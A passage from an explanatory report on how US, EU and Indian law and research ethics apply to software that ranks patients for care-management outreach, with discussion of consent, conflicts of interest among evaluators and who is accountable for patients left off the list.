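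The law on unintended bias, the usual kind in a ranking, is also unsettled. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing *disparate-impact* liability, which is liability for practices that unintentionally harm one group more than another.

In principle, the regulation could help Joan, but only if she ranked low because of one of the six characteristics. A score that is wrong about her for some other reason doesn't break this rule. If the department finds discrimination, it can order a remedy for people who would have been in the programme had it not happened. Where one funded organisation controls another, the department can require either or both to act.

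She would also need to know about the ranking before she could complain. Many commenters on the draft rule asked for a duty to tell patients about such tools. The department declined because the tools may change often and telling patients costs money, though it called disclosure good practice. Patients can request their medical records, but the tool will appear in them only if someone has written it down.

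### Is the software a medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but Congress has exempted decision support software that meets four conditions. The FDA interprets these conditions in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The right-hand column below is a reading of that guidance, not an FDA ruling.

| Condition for exemption | Waymark's SARSA model |
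|---|---|
| Doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings | Met, since it uses patient records |
| Uses medical information about the patient or from accepted sources | Probably met |
| Supports a health care professional's decision without directing it | Doubtful |
| Lets the professional review the basis for the recommendation | Doubtful |

The third condition is a problem partly because of who uses the model. The FDA counts people as health care professionals if a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified them to provide health care. Many community health workers have no such credential. The same software might therefore be exempt when a nurse uses it but not when a community health worker does.

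The model also recommends a single action. The FDA accepts a ranked list of options as support, but a specific instruction about treatment fails the third condition. The agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but Carla needed help with both her housing and her diabetes. Showing staff all nine actions in ranked order would fit the condition better.

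FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that this leniency is a choice not to enforce the rules, so the agency could withdraw it. The 2026 guidance also drops a statement from 2022 that a risk score for a specific disease fails the third condition, so software that ranks patients by risk is more likely to be exempt.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, including how well it works for different groups. Staff who don't know what a score measures, like the blinded care teams at Providence, can't review its basis.

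All of this matters only if the software is meant to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software that only lists whom to phone may not meet that condition.

### When Medicaid algorithms cut home care

US courts have ruled on algorithms that decided how much care Medicaid patients received. In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm for setting weekly hours of home care for people with disabilities. The algorithm sorted people into groups, and each group got a fixed number of hours. Some people lost more than 20 hours a week. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new system because the department hadn't given the public proper notice of the change. The dispute also revealed errors in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy.

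Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell, the state's letters didn't explain why, and officials tried to keep the formula secret. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts in *K.W. v. Armstrong* because the letters were inadequate. The following year, the trial judge ruled that the system violated the constitutional right to due process because the formula rested on unreliable data and people had no fair way to challenge the result.

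The patients in the two states could go to court because they had lost care they were already getting. Federal Medicaid rules generally require written reasons and the chance of a hearing when a state or health plan denies, reduces or ends a covered service. Joan had neither applied for a service nor lost one. Sheth and colleagues note that nearly all state Medicaid programmes require care management, but that doesn't give any one patient a right to the next call.

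A patient's position would be stronger if she asked for care management and the plan refused, because she would then have a decision to challenge. But patients who don't know the service exists won't ask for it.

No federal Medicaid rule appears to cover how software ranks patients for outreach. State laws on health algorithms have tended to focus on denials of care. Since 2025, for example, California's SB 1120 has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, but giving a patient a low place on an outreach list isn't such a decision.

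### Europe and India

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including triaging emergency patients and deciding on behalf of a public authority whether people are eligible for essential services, such as health care. An outreach list doesn't fit either use neatly, but it would come close to the second if a public health service used it to decide who got a place in a programme. Software can also be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, as most software that guides diagnosis or treatment does under EU device rules.

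According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Once the duties begin, organisations that use a listed system to help make decisions about people will have to tell those people, and anyone seriously affected will be able to ask for an explanation.

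EU data protection law limits important decisions made entirely by software. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a ranked list of patients that staff simply work through from the top, but a patient would have to show that not getting a call affected her seriously enough for the law to apply.

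India has guidance on health AI but few binding rules specific to it. In 2023, the Indian Council of Medical Research issued ethical guidelines that call for ethics review, informed consent, fairness and human oversight, but they don't have the force of a statute. In November 2025, the government published national AI guidelines that rely mainly on existing laws instead of proposing a general AI act.

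The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 will matter more to a charity like ARMMAN. Under the timetable set in November 2025, most of its duties begin in May 2027. An organisation that uses personal data to make a decision about someone will have to ensure the data are accurate and complete. SAHELI's records contain incomes estimated by hospital supervisors, which are already a technical problem and would then be a legal one too.

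The act's research exemption doesn't cover data used for decisions about particular people, so a programme couldn't rely on it for its weekly list. The organisation that decides how to use the data stays responsible when another company processes them on its behalf. Women will be able to see and correct their data and file complaints, but the act doesn't give them a right to an explanation of their rank.

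### What did patients agree to?

An outside ethics board approved the SARSA study and waived patient consent, and the researchers removed identifying details from the records. Such waivers are common for studies of old records, because asking thousands of people would be difficult and the analysis doesn't change anyone's care. That reasoning wouldn't apply if Waymark used the model to choose what help patients received.

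In India, Dasgupta and colleagues obtained verbal consent for their trial of mothers' health behaviour. ARMMAN's own ethics board approved the trial, and the team entered it in India's public trial registry. Verbal consent suits a phone service whose users include women who can't read. But in their short ethics statement, the researchers don't say whether the women knew that an algorithm would choose who got a call.

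Verma and colleagues report that SAHELI's team recorded consent at each stage, in a language the community chose. Only ARMMAN could share the data, and Google could not use them commercially.

Consent to a ranking also means little without an alternative. If the programme drops a woman from the list because she refuses to let software rank her, she loses any chance of a call. The programme could instead give her a place in a rotation.

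### Who evaluated the systems?

The four Waymark employees who co-wrote the Providence study have salaries and stock options from the company. They disclose this and say that the algorithms may benefit the company financially. All four helped design the study, and two of them analysed the data. The fifth author, who works for Providence and declared no conflicts, reviewed the manuscript. The code is public, but restrictions from health plans and providers prevent the researchers from sharing the data publicly.

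Someone outside Waymark should repeat the analysis in a study that reports halving acute care events by reordering a list, particularly when the company's income depends on reducing those events. That financial interest doesn't make the result wrong. A health plan could require the repeat analysis in its contract and give an outside statistician access to the data.

The Indian evaluations weren't independent either. Five of the six authors of the health-behaviour trial worked for Google DeepMind or ARMMAN, and Google's charitable arm supported SAHELI. Google and ARMMAN both had reputations to protect, although SAHELI wasn't a commercial product like Waymark's service.

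### Does human sign-off settle the matter?

A common answer is that software only advises and a human decides. This is partly right, since Carla's worker may know about the eviction when it isn't in the model's data. Naming a responsible person also prevents a programme from blaming the computer. US device law follows similar reasoning and exempts decision support only if a professional can review it and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

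One objection to sign-off is that it can put the blame on the person with the least control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. SAHELI's callers, for example, could not override its recommendations. Community health workers may also have less training and job security than the doctors and managers who approve the software.

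Holding a worker responsible for signing off on a recommendation is fair only if she could have known about the problem, had time to deal with it and was free to act. If Carla's worker knew about the eviction and could easily have overridden the software, she shares the responsibility for following it. If the supervisor allowed five minutes per patient and discouraged overrides, the supervisor bears much more of the responsibility. The developer should answer for a model that ignores housing if the developer claims otherwise.

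None of this helps Joan, because no worker can sign off on a patient she never sees. Staff couldn't check everyone left off the list either. In a programme with 20,000 women and 1,000 calls a week, one minute on each of the other 19,000 would take more than 300 hours.

Someone with authority over the whole list has to answer for the people it leaves out. A programme could name a manager who approves the score, the cut-off and any rule that excludes patients, and who can suspend the list. In the US, organisations covered by Section 1557 with at least 15 employees must already appoint a coordinator to oversee compliance with its discrimination rules. The coordinator could review which patients never get called, but the manager would still have to answer for errors unrelated to discrimination.

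Patients also need a way to get help without proving that the ranking was wrong. In ARMMAN's 2021 trial, women could ask for a live call. A programme could mention this option in its automated messages and set aside some calls for women who ask. This wouldn't reach women who never hear the messages, but it would give many others a way to get a call despite a bad score.
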